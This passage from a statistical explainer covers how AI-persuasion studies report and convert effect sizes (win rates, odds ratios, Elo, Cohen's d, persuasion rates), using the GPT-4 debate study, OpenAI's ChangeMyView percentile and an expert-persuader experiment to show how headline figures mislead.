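The team probably didn't make such a count. The 64.4 percent figure matches the win rate implied by the odds ratio to three digits, and the working paper doesn't score any debate as won or lost. The design doesn't allow such scoring within a single debate, because the researchers measure only the opinion of the person debating GPT-4, and GPT-4 has no rating of its own that could move. Comparing the AI with a human persuader therefore requires two listeners from separate debates. The 64.4 percent is best understood as the odds ratio in another form, and it is just as uncertain. The ends of the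 interval, 26.0 and 160.7 percent, convert to win rates of 56 and 72 percent.

### How the figure travelled

Springer Nature, the journal's publisher, announced that large language models were more persuasive than humans 64 percent of the time when they adapted their arguments to personal information. That figure excludes ties. Scimex, a science news site, carries the press release under the title *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* and adds a summary that calls GPT-4 "64% more persuasive", which is a different claim. A win rate of 50 percent means that two persuaders are equal, so 64 percent is 14 percentage points above parity, and it doesn't measure how much more anyone's opinion moved.

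Ticong's (2025) article for the technology site eWeek, *‘Fascinating and Terrifying’: AI Wins 64% of Online Arguments Compared to Humans*, treats the figure as a share of debates won. Ticong mentions further down that the 64.4 percent refers to debates "with clear results", but most people who see a headline don't read that far. Ticong also writes that the AI was "81% more likely to shift opinions", which confuses odds with probability. If half the people who debated a human had ended up on their opponent's side, the odds ratio would imply that 64.4 percent of those who debated GPT-4 did so, an increase of 29 percent.

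If 64.4 percent of the GPT-4 group and 50 percent of the other group end up agreeing, GPT-4 wins 32 percent of all pairs, loses 18 percent and ties the other 50 percent. The headline result could therefore also be reported as GPT-4 winning about a third of comparisons and losing about a fifth.

Dolan (2025), in *Scientists demonstrate that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality"*, reported the condition about ties correctly. Salvi left it out when he told the same outlet that 64 percent is "a landslide". It would be a landslide as a share of voters in an election, but this figure is not a share of voters. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a paper on medical information, also leaves out ties when it says GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4 percent of the time.

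### What a win rate compares

A win rate can compare at least four kinds of things:

- The attitudes of two recipients, one from each condition. The 60 percent in the running example is a win rate of this kind.
- The average effects of two messages, each read by many people.
- The average results of two persuaders, each of whom talked with many people.
- Two texts, when a judge picks the more convincing one or grades them both.

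The first three can give very different percentages for the same difference in persuasion. Suppose people who talk with an AI end at a mean of 55 and people who talk with a human persuader end at a mean of 50, with a standard deviation of 28 in both groups. If researchers draw one person from each group, the AI's listener gives the higher answer only 55 percent of the time, because people's existing opinions differ far more than 5 points. If they compare averages over many conversations, most of those differences cancel out:

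| Conversations averaged for each persuader | Win rate of the AI |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 25 | 74% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 500 | 99.8% |

The AI is 5 points better in every row, so a win rate of 99.8 percent between persuaders in one paper and a win rate of 55 percent between recipients in another may reflect the same gap. The next section gives the formula that links such a gap to a win rate.

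The table assumes that all the human persuaders are equally good. If their true averages vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 5 points, the AI beats 84 percent of them, and further averaging does not raise that figure. The figure is useful for estimating how many people could do better than the AI. The win rate between recipients doesn't measure this, because it mixes differences between persuaders with differences between recipients.

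Judges' choices are only a proxy for persuasion. If one text is slightly better written, nine out of ten judges may prefer it, even if both texts would change readers' opinions equally.

### Ties and opponents

Researchers can drop ties, count each as half a win, or count them as failures to win. If a persuader wins 30 of 100 comparisons, loses 20 and ties in 50, these rules give win rates of 60, 55 and 30 percent. The choice hardly matters on a 0–100 scale, where two people seldom give exactly the same answer, but it can change readers' conclusions on a five-point scale or with yes-or-no outcomes.

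Dropping ties can also make a tiny effect look substantial. Suppose a human persuader changes the minds of 1 percent of listeners and an AI changes the minds of 1.8 percent. About 97 percent of pairs are ties, since neither listener was persuaded. The AI wins 64 percent of the remaining pairs, the same figure as in the GPT-4 study.

The human opponent affects the result just as much. In the debate study, the opponents were other participants who had a few minutes to defend a side they hadn't chosen. Salvi and colleagues checked whether people argue worse for positions they don't believe in. In the debates between humans, they found no sign that opponents who agreed with their assigned side were more persuasive (P = 0.18, with an estimate in the opposite direction). This doesn't show how GPT-4 would do against skilled persuaders. Later researchers have chosen stronger opponents. Those in *AI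 out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) range from laypeople to professional canvassers and world championship debaters, so a win rate against one of these groups can't be used as the win rate against another.

### Winning without moving anyone

A win rate compares two persuaders only with each other, so it doesn't show whether either one did better than a control group. Suppose the control group's mean is 45, and an AI that brings its listeners to 55 has a win rate of 55 percent over a human who brings them to 50. Both have persuaded their listeners. The AI would have the same win rate if its listeners stayed at 45 and the human's fell to 40, even though the AI would have had no effect and the human would have moved listeners in the wrong direction.

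This happened in the working paper by Salvi and colleagues. On a 1–5 scale, people who debated another human moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent's side, while people who debated personalized GPT-4 moved 0.14 points towards it. On a 0–100 scale, that is 5.5 points away and 3.5 points towards, a gap of 9 points. More than half of the gap comes from the movement away from human opponents. People who debated GPT-4 without personalization also moved away from its side on average.

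Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves, because they wrote arguments for their own side before reading their opponent's. The experiment can't separate this self-persuasion from the opponents' influence, because it had no condition in which people wrote arguments without facing an opponent. Personalized GPT-4 may have had to overcome substantial self-persuasion, in which case its effect was larger than 3.5 points. But readers can't tell from either the 81.2 percent or the 64.4 percent that opinions shifted so little, or that they moved, on average, away from the human opponents' side.

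### OpenAI's ChangeMyView percentile

Until early 2025, OpenAI used a win rate to help judge whether its models were dangerously persuasive, but called it a percentile. The *o1 system card* (2024), OpenAI's report on safety testing of its o1 model, explains the method. The company took posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users explain an opinion, invite others to change it, and award a "delta" to replies that succeed. OpenAI collected existing persuasive replies by humans and had its models write replies to the same kind of post. Human evaluators then read a post with either a human or an AI reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, for a total of 3,000 evaluations.

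OpenAI defined the percentile as the probability that evaluators rate a random AI reply as more persuasive than a random human one. GPT-4o, o1, o1-preview and o1-mini all scored about 80 to 90 percent, and the company said it would consider a score above the 95th percentile clearly superhuman.

The evaluators, who hadn't written the original posts, graded the text of the replies, and nobody measured whether a model's reply changed an opinion. The human baseline is also hard to interpret. A sample of "persuasive" replies is a tougher comparison than a sample of all replies, but Reddit users aren't professional writers. OpenAI also doesn't say how it handled ties, which are common when two people grade on a scale from 1 to 5.

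Noise in the evaluators' grades is another problem with treating the win rate as a percentile. Suppose every human reply deserves a 3 and every AI reply a 4, and individual grades scatter around these values with a standard deviation of 0.7. The AI is then better than every human, but it wins only about 84 percent of comparisons between single grades (ignoring rounding to whole numbers). OpenAI's method would place it around the 84th percentile, well short of "superhuman". Averaging many grades for each reply before comparing them would have removed most of this distortion. OpenAI itself described the percentile as a rough interpretation.

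The same document contains a second win rate, from a test in which people saw two short political messages by different models and chose the one they would find more persuasive on social media. A version of o1 without its safety restrictions won 47.1 percent of the time against the latest GPT-4o. The same model scored higher in the first test, between 80 and 90 percent, mainly because its opponents there were Reddit users rather than another language model.

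OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* still lists the ChangeMyView test and rates the model's persuasion risk as "Medium", the same as o1's. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it had used to give these ratings. This ended the rating that the percentile had supported, but the percentile still records how evaluators graded 2024 models against a particular set of forum replies.

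### Bradley–Terry and Elo scores

When more than two persuaders compete, researchers can summarize all the win rates with one score for each. The Bradley–Terry model gives persuader $i$ a score $\theta_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

The odds of winning are therefore $e^{\theta_i - \theta_j}$, and they multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B with odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 2 to 1, the model predicts that A beats C with odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent of the time. That prediction fails if, for example, A does well against B on economic topics but loses to C on moral ones, because a single score per persuader can't represent such a pattern.

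Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve with different units:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

A 100-point lead in Elo rating corresponds to an expected win rate of 64 percent. The basic formulas don't account for ties, so analysts have to drop them, count each as half a win for both sides, or extend the model.

Only differences between ratings affect the predictions, so adding 500 points to every rating changes none of them. Analysts usually fix the average at a round number. Suppose three persuaders have ratings of 1100, 1000 and 900, and a fourth joins with a rating of 700. To keep the average at 1000, the analyst has to raise all four ratings by 75 points. The leader now has 1175, although the leader is no more persuasive than before. Ratings from two separate pools are therefore not comparable unless some persuaders took part in both.

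Elo differences also depend on the unit compared. The 5-point gap between the AI and the human persuader above equals about 35 Elo points if researchers compare single recipients and more than 1,000 if they compare averages of 500 conversations. Neither figure shows whether any persuader in the pool changed anyone's mind. If the outcome is the recipients' attitude, researchers can check this by entering the control condition as another competitor, because a persuader rated below it did worse than no message.

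## Converting one metric into another

To compare a paper that reports scale points with one that reports a win rate, a reader has to convert one of the figures. The formulas are short, and most assume that the answers in each group follow a normal curve. Many also need a fact about the comparison group, such as its standard deviation or its share of supporters, and papers often leave that out.

### From scale points to shares and win rates

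In the running example, the control group's mean is 45, the treated group's mean is 55 and both groups have a standard deviation of 28. Dividing the 10-point shift by the standard deviation gives a *d* of 0.36, as long as that standard deviation is for individual raw answers. Multiplying *d* by the same standard deviation converts it back to scale points.

The next step uses the function $\Phi(z)$, which gives the proportion of a normal curve that lies below a point $z$ standard deviations above its mean. $\Phi(0)$ is 50 percent and $\Phi(1)$ is 84.1 percent. The share of a group that answers above a cut $c$ is then

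$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\bar{Y} - c}{s}\right)$$

If people who score above 50 count as supporters, the control group's mean is 5/28 of a standard deviation below the cutoff, and 42.9 percent of the group are supporters. The treated group's mean is the same distance above the cutoff, so 57.1 percent are supporters, a gain of 14.2 percentage points.

*Dichotomisation of a continuous outcome and effect on meta-analyses*, an article about medical research, calls this calculation the distributional approach and suggests that researchers present its result alongside the difference in means. An analyst who has each study's means and standard deviations can apply the same cutoff to all of them, whichever cutoff the original teams chose, but the method assumes normality.

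Readers who have only *d* can still calculate the treated group's share if they also know the control group's share $p_c$:

$$p_t = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_c) + d\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses $\Phi$, turning a share back into a distance from the mean. *Patient-reported outcomes in meta-analyses*, a guide to making medical results easier to interpret, includes tables relating *d*, the control group's response rate and the resulting difference in shares. The tables assume both groups have the same spread. The difference in shares depends heavily on the control group's rate. For example, a *d* of 0.36 raises support by 14 percentage points from a starting share of 43 percent, by 8 points from 10 percent and by 5 points from 90 percent.

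With full exposure and no backlash, the persuasion rate is $(p_t - p_c)/(1 - p_c)$, or 24.8 percent in the running example.

For the win rate between two recipients, draw one person at random from each group and subtract the control answer from the treated one. Over many draws, these differences have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of $28\sqrt{2}$, because both people's answers vary. The treated person gives the higher answer whenever the difference is above zero, which has the probability

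$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

A *d* of 0.36 corresponds to a 60 percent chance that a randomly chosen treated person scores higher than a randomly chosen control person. *Generalizations and Extensions of the Probability of Superiority Effect Size Estimator* (Ruscio and Gera, 2013) traces this measure to McGraw and Wong (1992), who calculated it by assuming normally distributed answers and equal variances. An analyst with the individual answers needs neither assumption. She can compare every treated person with every control person, count the pairs in which the treated person scores higher, add half the number of ties, and divide by the total number of pairs.

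If each persuader's result is an average over $n$ conversations, the noise shrinks and the win rate becomes $\Phi(d\sqrt{n/2})$. This is the formula behind the rise from 55 to 99.8 percent for an AI that is 5 points better than a human persuader. When the human persuaders also differ in skill, with a standard deviation of $s_h$ between their true averages, the probability that the AI beats a randomly chosen one is

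$$\Phi\left(\frac{\text{gap in points}}{\sqrt{2s^2/n + s_h^2}}\right)$$

With very many conversations, the first term under the root vanishes and only the differences in skill matter.

### Odds ratios and the logistic curve

The usual conversion from *d* to an odds ratio is

$$\text{OR} = e^{\pi d/\sqrt{3}}$$

and gives 1.91 for the running example. The factor $\pi/\sqrt{3}$, about 1.81, is the standard deviation of the standard logistic curve. If answers follow logistic curves with equal spread, moving the mean by one standard deviation raises the logarithm of the odds by 1.81 at every possible cut. One odds ratio then describes the whole scale.

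The odds ratio calculated directly from 42.9 and 57.1 percent is 1.77. The gap arises because those shares come from a normal curve, on which the odds ratio depends on the cut. The log odds rise by about 1.6 per standard deviation near the middle of the curve and faster further out. In the running example, the odds ratio is 1.77 at a cut of 50, 1.93 at 80 and 2.15 at 95. *Converting odds ratio to effect size* (2000) plots log odds against distances on the normal curve and fits a straight line with a slope of 1.81, a compromise between the slower rise near the middle and the faster rise further out.

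To convert an odds ratio to *d*, an analyst divides its natural logarithm by 1.81. In this example, the odds ratio of 1.77 becomes a *d* of 0.31, but the true value is 0.36. Some analysts divide by 1.65, which suits normally distributed answers better here and gives 0.35. Errors also build up over successive conversions. Converting *d* to an odds ratio gives 1.91, and applying that to a control share of 42.9 percent gives 59.0 percent for the treated group. That is a gain of 16 percentage points, while the direct calculation gives 14.

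Odds ratios, like *d*, contain no information about the size of a scale point. *Converting odds ratio to effect size* states that studies reporting odds ratios are comparable in absolute terms only if their underlying standard deviations are equal.

An odds ratio from a proportional-odds model can also become a win rate in which ties count as half. *Median bias reduction in cumulative link models* (2020) reproduces an approximation by Agresti and Kateri (2017):

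$$\frac{e^{\beta/\sqrt{2}}}{1 + e^{\beta/\sqrt{2}}}$$

where $\beta$ is the logarithm of the odds ratio. For the 1.812 that Salvi and colleagues reported for GPT-4, this gives 60.4 percent. That is close to the 59.8 percent from the exact formula for a very fine scale and well short of the published 64.4 percent.

The table collects the conversions for the running example.

| Target metric | Calculation | Assumptions beyond the two means | Result |
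|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized mean difference | 10/28 | Raw standard deviation, equal in both groups | 0.36 |
| Shares above 50 | Φ(−5/28) and Φ(5/28) | Standard deviations, normal answers | 42.9% and 57.1% |
| Gain in supporters | 57.1 − 42.9 | As for the shares | 14.2 percentage points |
| Persuasion rate | 14.2/57.1 | As for the shares, plus full exposure and no backlash | 24.8% |
| Win rate between recipients | Φ(0.36/√2) | Normal answers, equal spreads | 60% |
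| Odds ratio from *d* | exp(1.81 × 0.36) | Logistic answers, equal spreads | 1.91 |
| Odds ratio at the midpoint | (57.1/42.9)/(42.9/57.1) | As for the shares | 1.77 |

### How a conversion can reverse a ranking

Suppose a second study also finds a shift of 10 scale points, but on an issue that most people already support. The mean is 70 in the control group and 80 in the treated group, and the standard deviation is 20.

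| Metric | Running example (45 to 55, SD 28) | High-support study (70 to 80, SD 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale points | 10 | 10 |
| *d* | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Shares above 50 | 42.9% to 57.1% | 84.1% to 93.3% |
| Gain in supporters, in percentage points | 14.2 | 9.2 |
| Persuasion rate | 24.8% | 58% |
| Win rate between recipients | 60% | 64% |
| Odds ratio at the midpoint | 1.77 | 2.63 |

Both messages shift attitudes by 10 scale points. The high-support study has the higher *d*, win rate, odds ratio and persuasion rate, while the running example gained more supporters. Opinions in the high-support study vary less, so 10 points is larger relative to their spread, but few people were below the midpoint to win over. The high-support study's persuasion rate is much higher because the denominator is only the 16 percent who were unconvinced.

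An opponent of either message could choose the metric that makes it look weaker. A campaign that needs more supporters would prefer the running example's message in its own setting, but the campaign could not infer that the message is better written, because the starting opinions alone can explain the difference.

A normal curve with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 20 would put 16 percent of answers above 100, which no participant can give. Beta distributions, which stay within the scale, give about 82 and 90 percent above the midpoint for the same means and standard deviations, a gain of about 7 percentage points. The reversal therefore still holds with a more realistic shape. The running example's shares stay at 43 and 57 percent with beta distributions because its means are close to the middle of the scale.

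### When the formulas break

Many people answer 0, 50 or 100 on a 0–100 scale, so the share above the midpoint depends on which of these groups a message moves. In a hypothetical control group, 30 percent answer 0, 50 percent answer 50 and 20 percent answer 100, for a mean of 45. One message moves a fifth of all participants from 0 to 50, and another moves a fifth from 50 to 100. Both raise the mean to 55, but the share above 50 stays at 20 percent with the first message and rises to 40 percent with the second. The normal formula, given each group's mean and standard deviation, predicts gains of about 13 and 10 percentage points, so it gets both gains and their order wrong.

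Ruscio and Gera reanalyse a survey that can be used to check the normal formula against real answers. In it, 516 people rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to accept a stranger's hypothetical offer of casual sex. Men had a mean of 3.74 and a standard deviation of 2.16, and women had a mean of 1.37 and a standard deviation of 0.97. Most women (82 percent) chose 1. Comparing every man with every woman, and counting ties as half, gives men a win rate of 82 percent, close to the formula's 84. The formula is much less accurate for the share of people above a cut. With a cut at 1.5, it puts 85 percent of men and 45 percent of women above it, but the real figures were 74 and 18 percent, so the formula gives a gap of 40 percentage points instead of 56. The win rate is less affected by these errors because it averages over the whole range of answers, while a share depends on how many people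 fall on each side of one point.

Unequal spreads are easier to deal with if the paper reports both standard deviations. An analyst can then calculate each group's share above a cut from that group's own standard deviation, and calculate the win rate with $\sqrt{s_t^2 + s_c^2}$ in place of $s\sqrt{2}$. If the treated group's standard deviation in the running example were 32, 56 percent of that group would be above 50, while assuming 28 would give 57 percent. The error is larger at a cut of 90, where the correct share would be 14 percent and assuming 28 would give 11 percent.

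Uneven effects can cause larger errors. The average in the running example would also rise by 10 points if the message moved only people who already supported the statement, by about 23 points each, but nobody would cross the midpoint. The treated group's answers would then no longer follow the normal curve that the formula requires, and an analyst who has only the two means can't detect this.

Most of these problems go away when a team publishes individual answers, or just the number of people who gave each answer, because readers can then calculate shares and wins directly.

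### What needs the baseline distribution

The conversions between *d*, the win rate and the odds ratio need only an assumption about the shape of the curves. The others also need information about the starting opinions:

- To turn scale points into *d*, or back, a reader needs the standard deviation.
- To turn scale points into a share above a cut, a reader needs the control mean and the standard deviation. From *d*, the control group's share is enough.
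- To turn a difference between two shares into a persuasion rate or an odds ratio, a reader needs the control group's share. A gain of 14 percentage points means a persuasion rate of 15 percent if support starts at 5 percent and 70 percent if it starts at 80.

Physicians have tried to convert *d* without using the control share. They often want the number needed to treat, which is how many patients must receive a treatment for one more of them to respond, or 1 divided by the difference in shares. Furukawa and Leucht (2011), in *How to Obtain NNT from Cohen's d*, tested two conversions on data from 4,278 individual patients in ten trials of schizophrenia drugs. They defined a response as a fall in symptoms of at least 10 percent, then 20 percent, and so on up to 90. Estimates from Kraemer and colleagues' method, which uses *d* alone, overlapped with the actual numbers in only 56 percent of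 cases.

The two invented studies show why. In persuasion, the number needed to treat is the number of conversations per additional supporter. Kraemer's method derives it from the win rate and gives 5.0 for the running example and 3.6 for the high-support study. The actual numbers are 7.1 and 10.9, so the method underestimates the number for both studies and ranks them in the wrong order.

Murad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *When continuous outcomes are measured using different scales*, list the ratio of the two means among the common ways of combining studies. This ratio makes sense for outcomes with a real zero, such as days in hospital. On an agreement scale, it depends on how the researchers number the options. Means of 45 and 55 on a 0–100 scale have a ratio of 1.22, but the same answers on a 1–7 scale have means of 3.7 and 4.3 and a ratio of 1.16.

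Even the complete distribution of final answers is not enough to calculate the share of initial opponents who switched, the effect on behaviour or the effect a month later.

### The expert-persuader study

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* is a good test for the formulas because it reports its results in most of these units. Its four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic. The first three experiments measured attitudes to ten British policy proposals, such as abolishing the two-child benefit cap, and scored each attitude as the mean of three 0–100 items. The median conversation lasted seven turns and 14 minutes.

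The 295 human persuaders fell into five groups: ordinary participants, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, debaters who had received coaching, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at key moments. The 19 canvassers in the third experiment had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, received the issues a week in advance and earned £140 an hour.

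The AI was more persuasive than every class of human persuader. Averaged over the first two experiments, it moved opinion by 13.9 scale points compared with the control group. In the third, the canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points (95% interval: 5.4 to 8.5), and the AI moved it 5.9 points more than they did (4.3 to 7.5). Coached debaters tied with the AI only when it was held to human speed and message length. Under that restriction, it sent messages of around 51 words after delays of around 92 seconds, and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. The researchers conclude that the AI's advantage comes from supplying more information quickly, although the restriction changed speed, length and content together.

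Some of the study's figures can be calculated from others by arithmetic. In the third experiment, the canvassers' effect was 6.9 points and the AI's was 5.9 points larger, so the AI's effect was 12.8 points. This requires no assumption about how the answers were distributed, because both effects use the same control group. Subtracting 6.9 from 13.9 would give a gap of 7.0 points, more than a point too large, because the 13.9 comes from a different experiment.

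Converting these points to *d* requires a standard deviation. With the running example's value of 28, the AI's 13.9-point effect relative to the control group is a *d* of 0.50, and its lead over the canvassers is a *d* of 0.21.

The share of opponents who became supporters is a harder test. Among people who initially opposed the proposal they discussed, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with humans. Suppose participants started out like those in the running example, with a mean of 45, a standard deviation of 28 and a correlation of 0.85 between first and second answers. A uniform shift of 13.9 points would then turn 38 percent of opponents into supporters, 10 percentage points fewer than the study found. For the canvassers' shift of 6.9 points, the same calculation gives 25 percent, which is within the published range for humans.

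To reach 48 percent from that baseline, the opponents would have to move by about 19 points. This is plausible, since opponents moved much further than the average participant in the Levers study. But noisier answers, or more opponents who started just below the midpoint, would also raise the share who switched. No one could have worked out from the 13.9 points alone which of these applied, or that nearly half the opponents would switch. Since some of them would have switched without any argument, the lead of 14 to 24 percentage points over the human persuaders is a safer figure than the 48 percent.

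The researchers also estimate that a new human persuader would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of being more persuasive than the AI. This win rate compares persuaders' true averages, so it depends on how much humans differ in skill. With a gap of 5.9 points and normally distributed skill, the chance is that small only if the standard deviation between human persuaders is below 1.9 points. The same gap gives a much higher win rate between individual recipients. If their answers have a standard deviation of 28 points, a randomly chosen listener of a canvasser gives an answer closer to the persuader's side than a randomly chosen listener of the AI 44 percent of the time.

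In a follow-up in September 2026, the AI's effect had fallen from an initial 12.9 points to 1.9. At the running example's baseline, that is a drop from 18 additional supporters per hundred people to fewer than 3, which no conversion of the immediate result could have predicted.

### Donations and the "more than 3x" claim

In the fourth experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from the same firm, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the firm had raised £824,297 between 2016 and 2023. The paper reports effects in percentage points of the bonus, so one point is an average of one penny per person. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6), a difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1).

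From these figures comes the statement in the abstract that the AI was "more than 3x more effective" than professional canvassers. The ratio is 21.3/6.6, or 3.2. Its weakness is the denominator, which could be anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Because both effects share a control group, the gap is known more precisely than either of them, and it helps to write the ratio as

$$\frac{21.3}{6.6} = 1 + \frac{14.7}{6.6}$$

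With the gap held at 14.7 pence, the AI was nearly 11 times as effective as the canvassers if their true effect is 1.5 pence, and 2.3 times as effective if it is 11.6 pence. Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a ratio, gives about 2.1 to 11.5 when applied to the published intervals and adjusted for the shared control group. The data are convincing evidence that the AI raised more money than the canvassers, and it probably produced at least twice the increase, but they can't establish that the ratio is above 3.

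The claim has also changed. The first version of the paper, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), described the AI as nearly three times as effective. It reported 17.2 pence for the AI and 6.4 for the canvassers, a gap of 10.8 and a ratio of 2.7. The canvassers' interval ran from 0.0 to 12.8 pence, so Fieller's method gives the ratio a lower limit of 1.6 and effectively no upper limit. Between the versions, the canvassers' estimate barely changed and the AI's rose by 4.1 pence. Anyone who quotes the ratio should say which version it comes from.

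The normal-distribution formula can't convert these amounts in pence into a share of donors, because donations cluster at zero and at the full pound. An average donation is the share of people who give multiplied by the average gift among those who do. In the June version, the AI raised the share who gave by 6.0 percentage points and the average gift among donors by 12.9 pence, compared with canvassers. Combining these two differences into the overall gap requires the canvassers' own share and average gift. Randomization only partly protects the comparison among donors, because the persuader influences who becomes a donor.

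The attitude results would have predicted the donation results poorly. The AI's effect on attitudes was 1.9 times the canvassers' (12.8 against 6.9 points), while its effect on giving was 3.2 times theirs, with the wide interval above. The AI also followed different instructions in the two experiments. In the attitude experiment it supplied as much relevant information as it could, and in the donation experiment it explained what individual gifts achieve.

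## Why equal numbers from two studies can mean different things

A correct conversion changes only the unit of a result. Suppose an AI moves people 2 scale points further than a human persuader does. If the standard deviation is 28, that difference is a *d* of 0.07, and it is still measured against a human persuader, for the same people, question and time of measurement. A second study could also report a *d* of 0.07, but for an AI compared with no message. The first AI may be highly persuasive, while the second has almost no effect.

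### One conversation, four results

To see how much the contrast matters, add two groups to the running example. Everyone starts at a mean of 43. People who have a neutral chat end at 45, those who read a written message at 51, those who talk with a human persuader at 53 and those who talk with the AI at 55. Researchers could report the effect of the AI conversation in four ways:

| What they subtract | Calculation | Scale points | *d* | Gain in supporters, in percentage points |
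|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI group's own earlier answers | 55 − 43 | 12 | 0.43 | 17 |
| Answers after a neutral chat | 55 − 45 | 10 | 0.36 | 14 |
| Answers after a written message | 55 − 51 | 4 | 0.14 | 6 |
| Answers after a human persuader | 55 − 53 | 2 | 0.07 | 3 |

Converting an effect to another metric doesn't change which comparison it measures, so it stays in the same row of this table. To get from the 2 points in the last row to the 10 in the second, a reader has to add the human persuader's own effect compared with the neutral chat, which is 8 points. If a paper gives only the AI's lead over humans, the reader can't work out that effect from the standard deviation or the shape of the curve.

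Which row to use depends on the decision. The 2-point figure is relevant to a campaign deciding whether to replace its canvassers with a chatbot, and the 10-point figure is relevant to one that would otherwise do nothing. The 12-point figure is wrong for both because it includes the control group's 2-point drift.

The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* show the same pattern with real data. The researchers compared the AI with a neutral chat and with several groups of human persuaders:

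| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with a neutral chat | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The two figures in each row add up to about 12.9 points, which is the AI's effect compared with a neutral chat, pooled across three experiments. The AI's lead nearly halves from the top row to the bottom because the human persuaders are better. The ordinary participants had no notice or practice, while the debaters had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and chose the issues. A team with less money for human persuaders would have reported a larger lead for the same AI.

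Even within this study, the AI's lead over elite debaters is 4.6 points if the researchers use the AI's conversations from all three experiments, and 6.0 points if they use only those from the debaters' own experiment. Both calculations are legitimate, and the 1.4-point difference is as large as some effects that other researchers report as findings.

A contrast is also easier to interpret if the two conditions differ in only one respect. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations to messages written by GPT-4.5, they excluded conversations in which a second model had selected the most persuasive replies, because the messages had been written without that help. The 3.6-point advantage they found for conversation therefore doesn't include the benefit of selecting replies.

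### A correction to a newsletter

Well-informed readers can mistake one contrast for another. In *Language models are persuasive*, a newsletter post from December 2025, Tom Stafford wrote that the Levers study and the voter study both measured persuasion as the difference between participants' answers before and after the conversation. A reader, Jan Zilinsky, pointed out that this was wrong, and on 12 December Stafford added a correction with an explanation from Ben Tappin, one of the Levers study's two lead authors. Tappin wrote that his team had asked for people's beliefs both times, but that "the outcome in the analysis is after-beliefs only", compared between the treated and control groups.

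In the example above, Stafford's description gives 12 points and Tappin's gives 10. The two would agree if the control group's answers had not changed. If news during the experiment had pushed opinion the other way, the before–after change would understate the effect instead of overstating it. A reader who sees only the treated group's change can't tell which of these happened.

Researchers can avoid this mistake and still analyse before–after changes if they compare the changes between groups. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison from an experiment with 7,996 readers. Each reader rated five political propositions, each before and after reading a paragraph. One paragraph was about an unrelated subject such as coral reefs, and the others were by people writing either alone or with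 AI help. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 scale points further than the unassisted ones. Subtracting one average change from the other cancels out any drift that affects ratings equally for both kinds of paragraph.

The choice of comparison also affects how impressive an effect seems. Stafford thinks the models in the two studies weren't especially persuasive, partly because, in his view, they didn't clearly outperform a static message. Hackenburg and colleagues did find a clear advantage over the static message right after the conversation, but it was only about 3 points. Their comparison with the control group shows an average effect of 9.4 points, and a reader who looks at that figure may be more worried than Stafford.

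### Supporting a petition and signing it

Two studies can use the same contrast and still measure different outcomes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* allows a direct comparison of attitudes and behaviour because the researchers recorded both for the same people. Participants talked with an AI about one of eight British petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons and the treatment of pigs, or had a neutral chat. They rated their support for the petition on a 1–7 scale before and after the conversation. They could then open a separate web page and sign the petition with their name and email address. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they completed every step.

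Compared with the neutral chat, the persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also increased support for the petition, by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment. But the versions of the conversation that increased support more did not consistently produce more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second, and neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

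A formula could convert gains in support into gains in signing only if the ratio between them stayed roughly constant, and in the first experiment it did not. Prompts that told the model to supply information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations and signing by 12 percentage points. Other prompts raised support by 0.07 standard deviations and signing by 13 percentage points. The ratio was therefore 60 percentage points of signing per standard deviation of support for the first kind of prompt and about 190 for the second. Applying the first ratio to the second kind of prompt would predict a gain in signing of about 4 percentage points, less than a third of the actual gain.

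The researchers think that attitudes and actions change for different reasons. In the first experiment, conditions in which people said they had learned more had larger effects on support (a correlation of 0.87) but not on signing (−0.15). In the second, supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but raised the signing rate the least, by 16.2 percentage points. Letting the model combine every technique raised it by 23.7 points.

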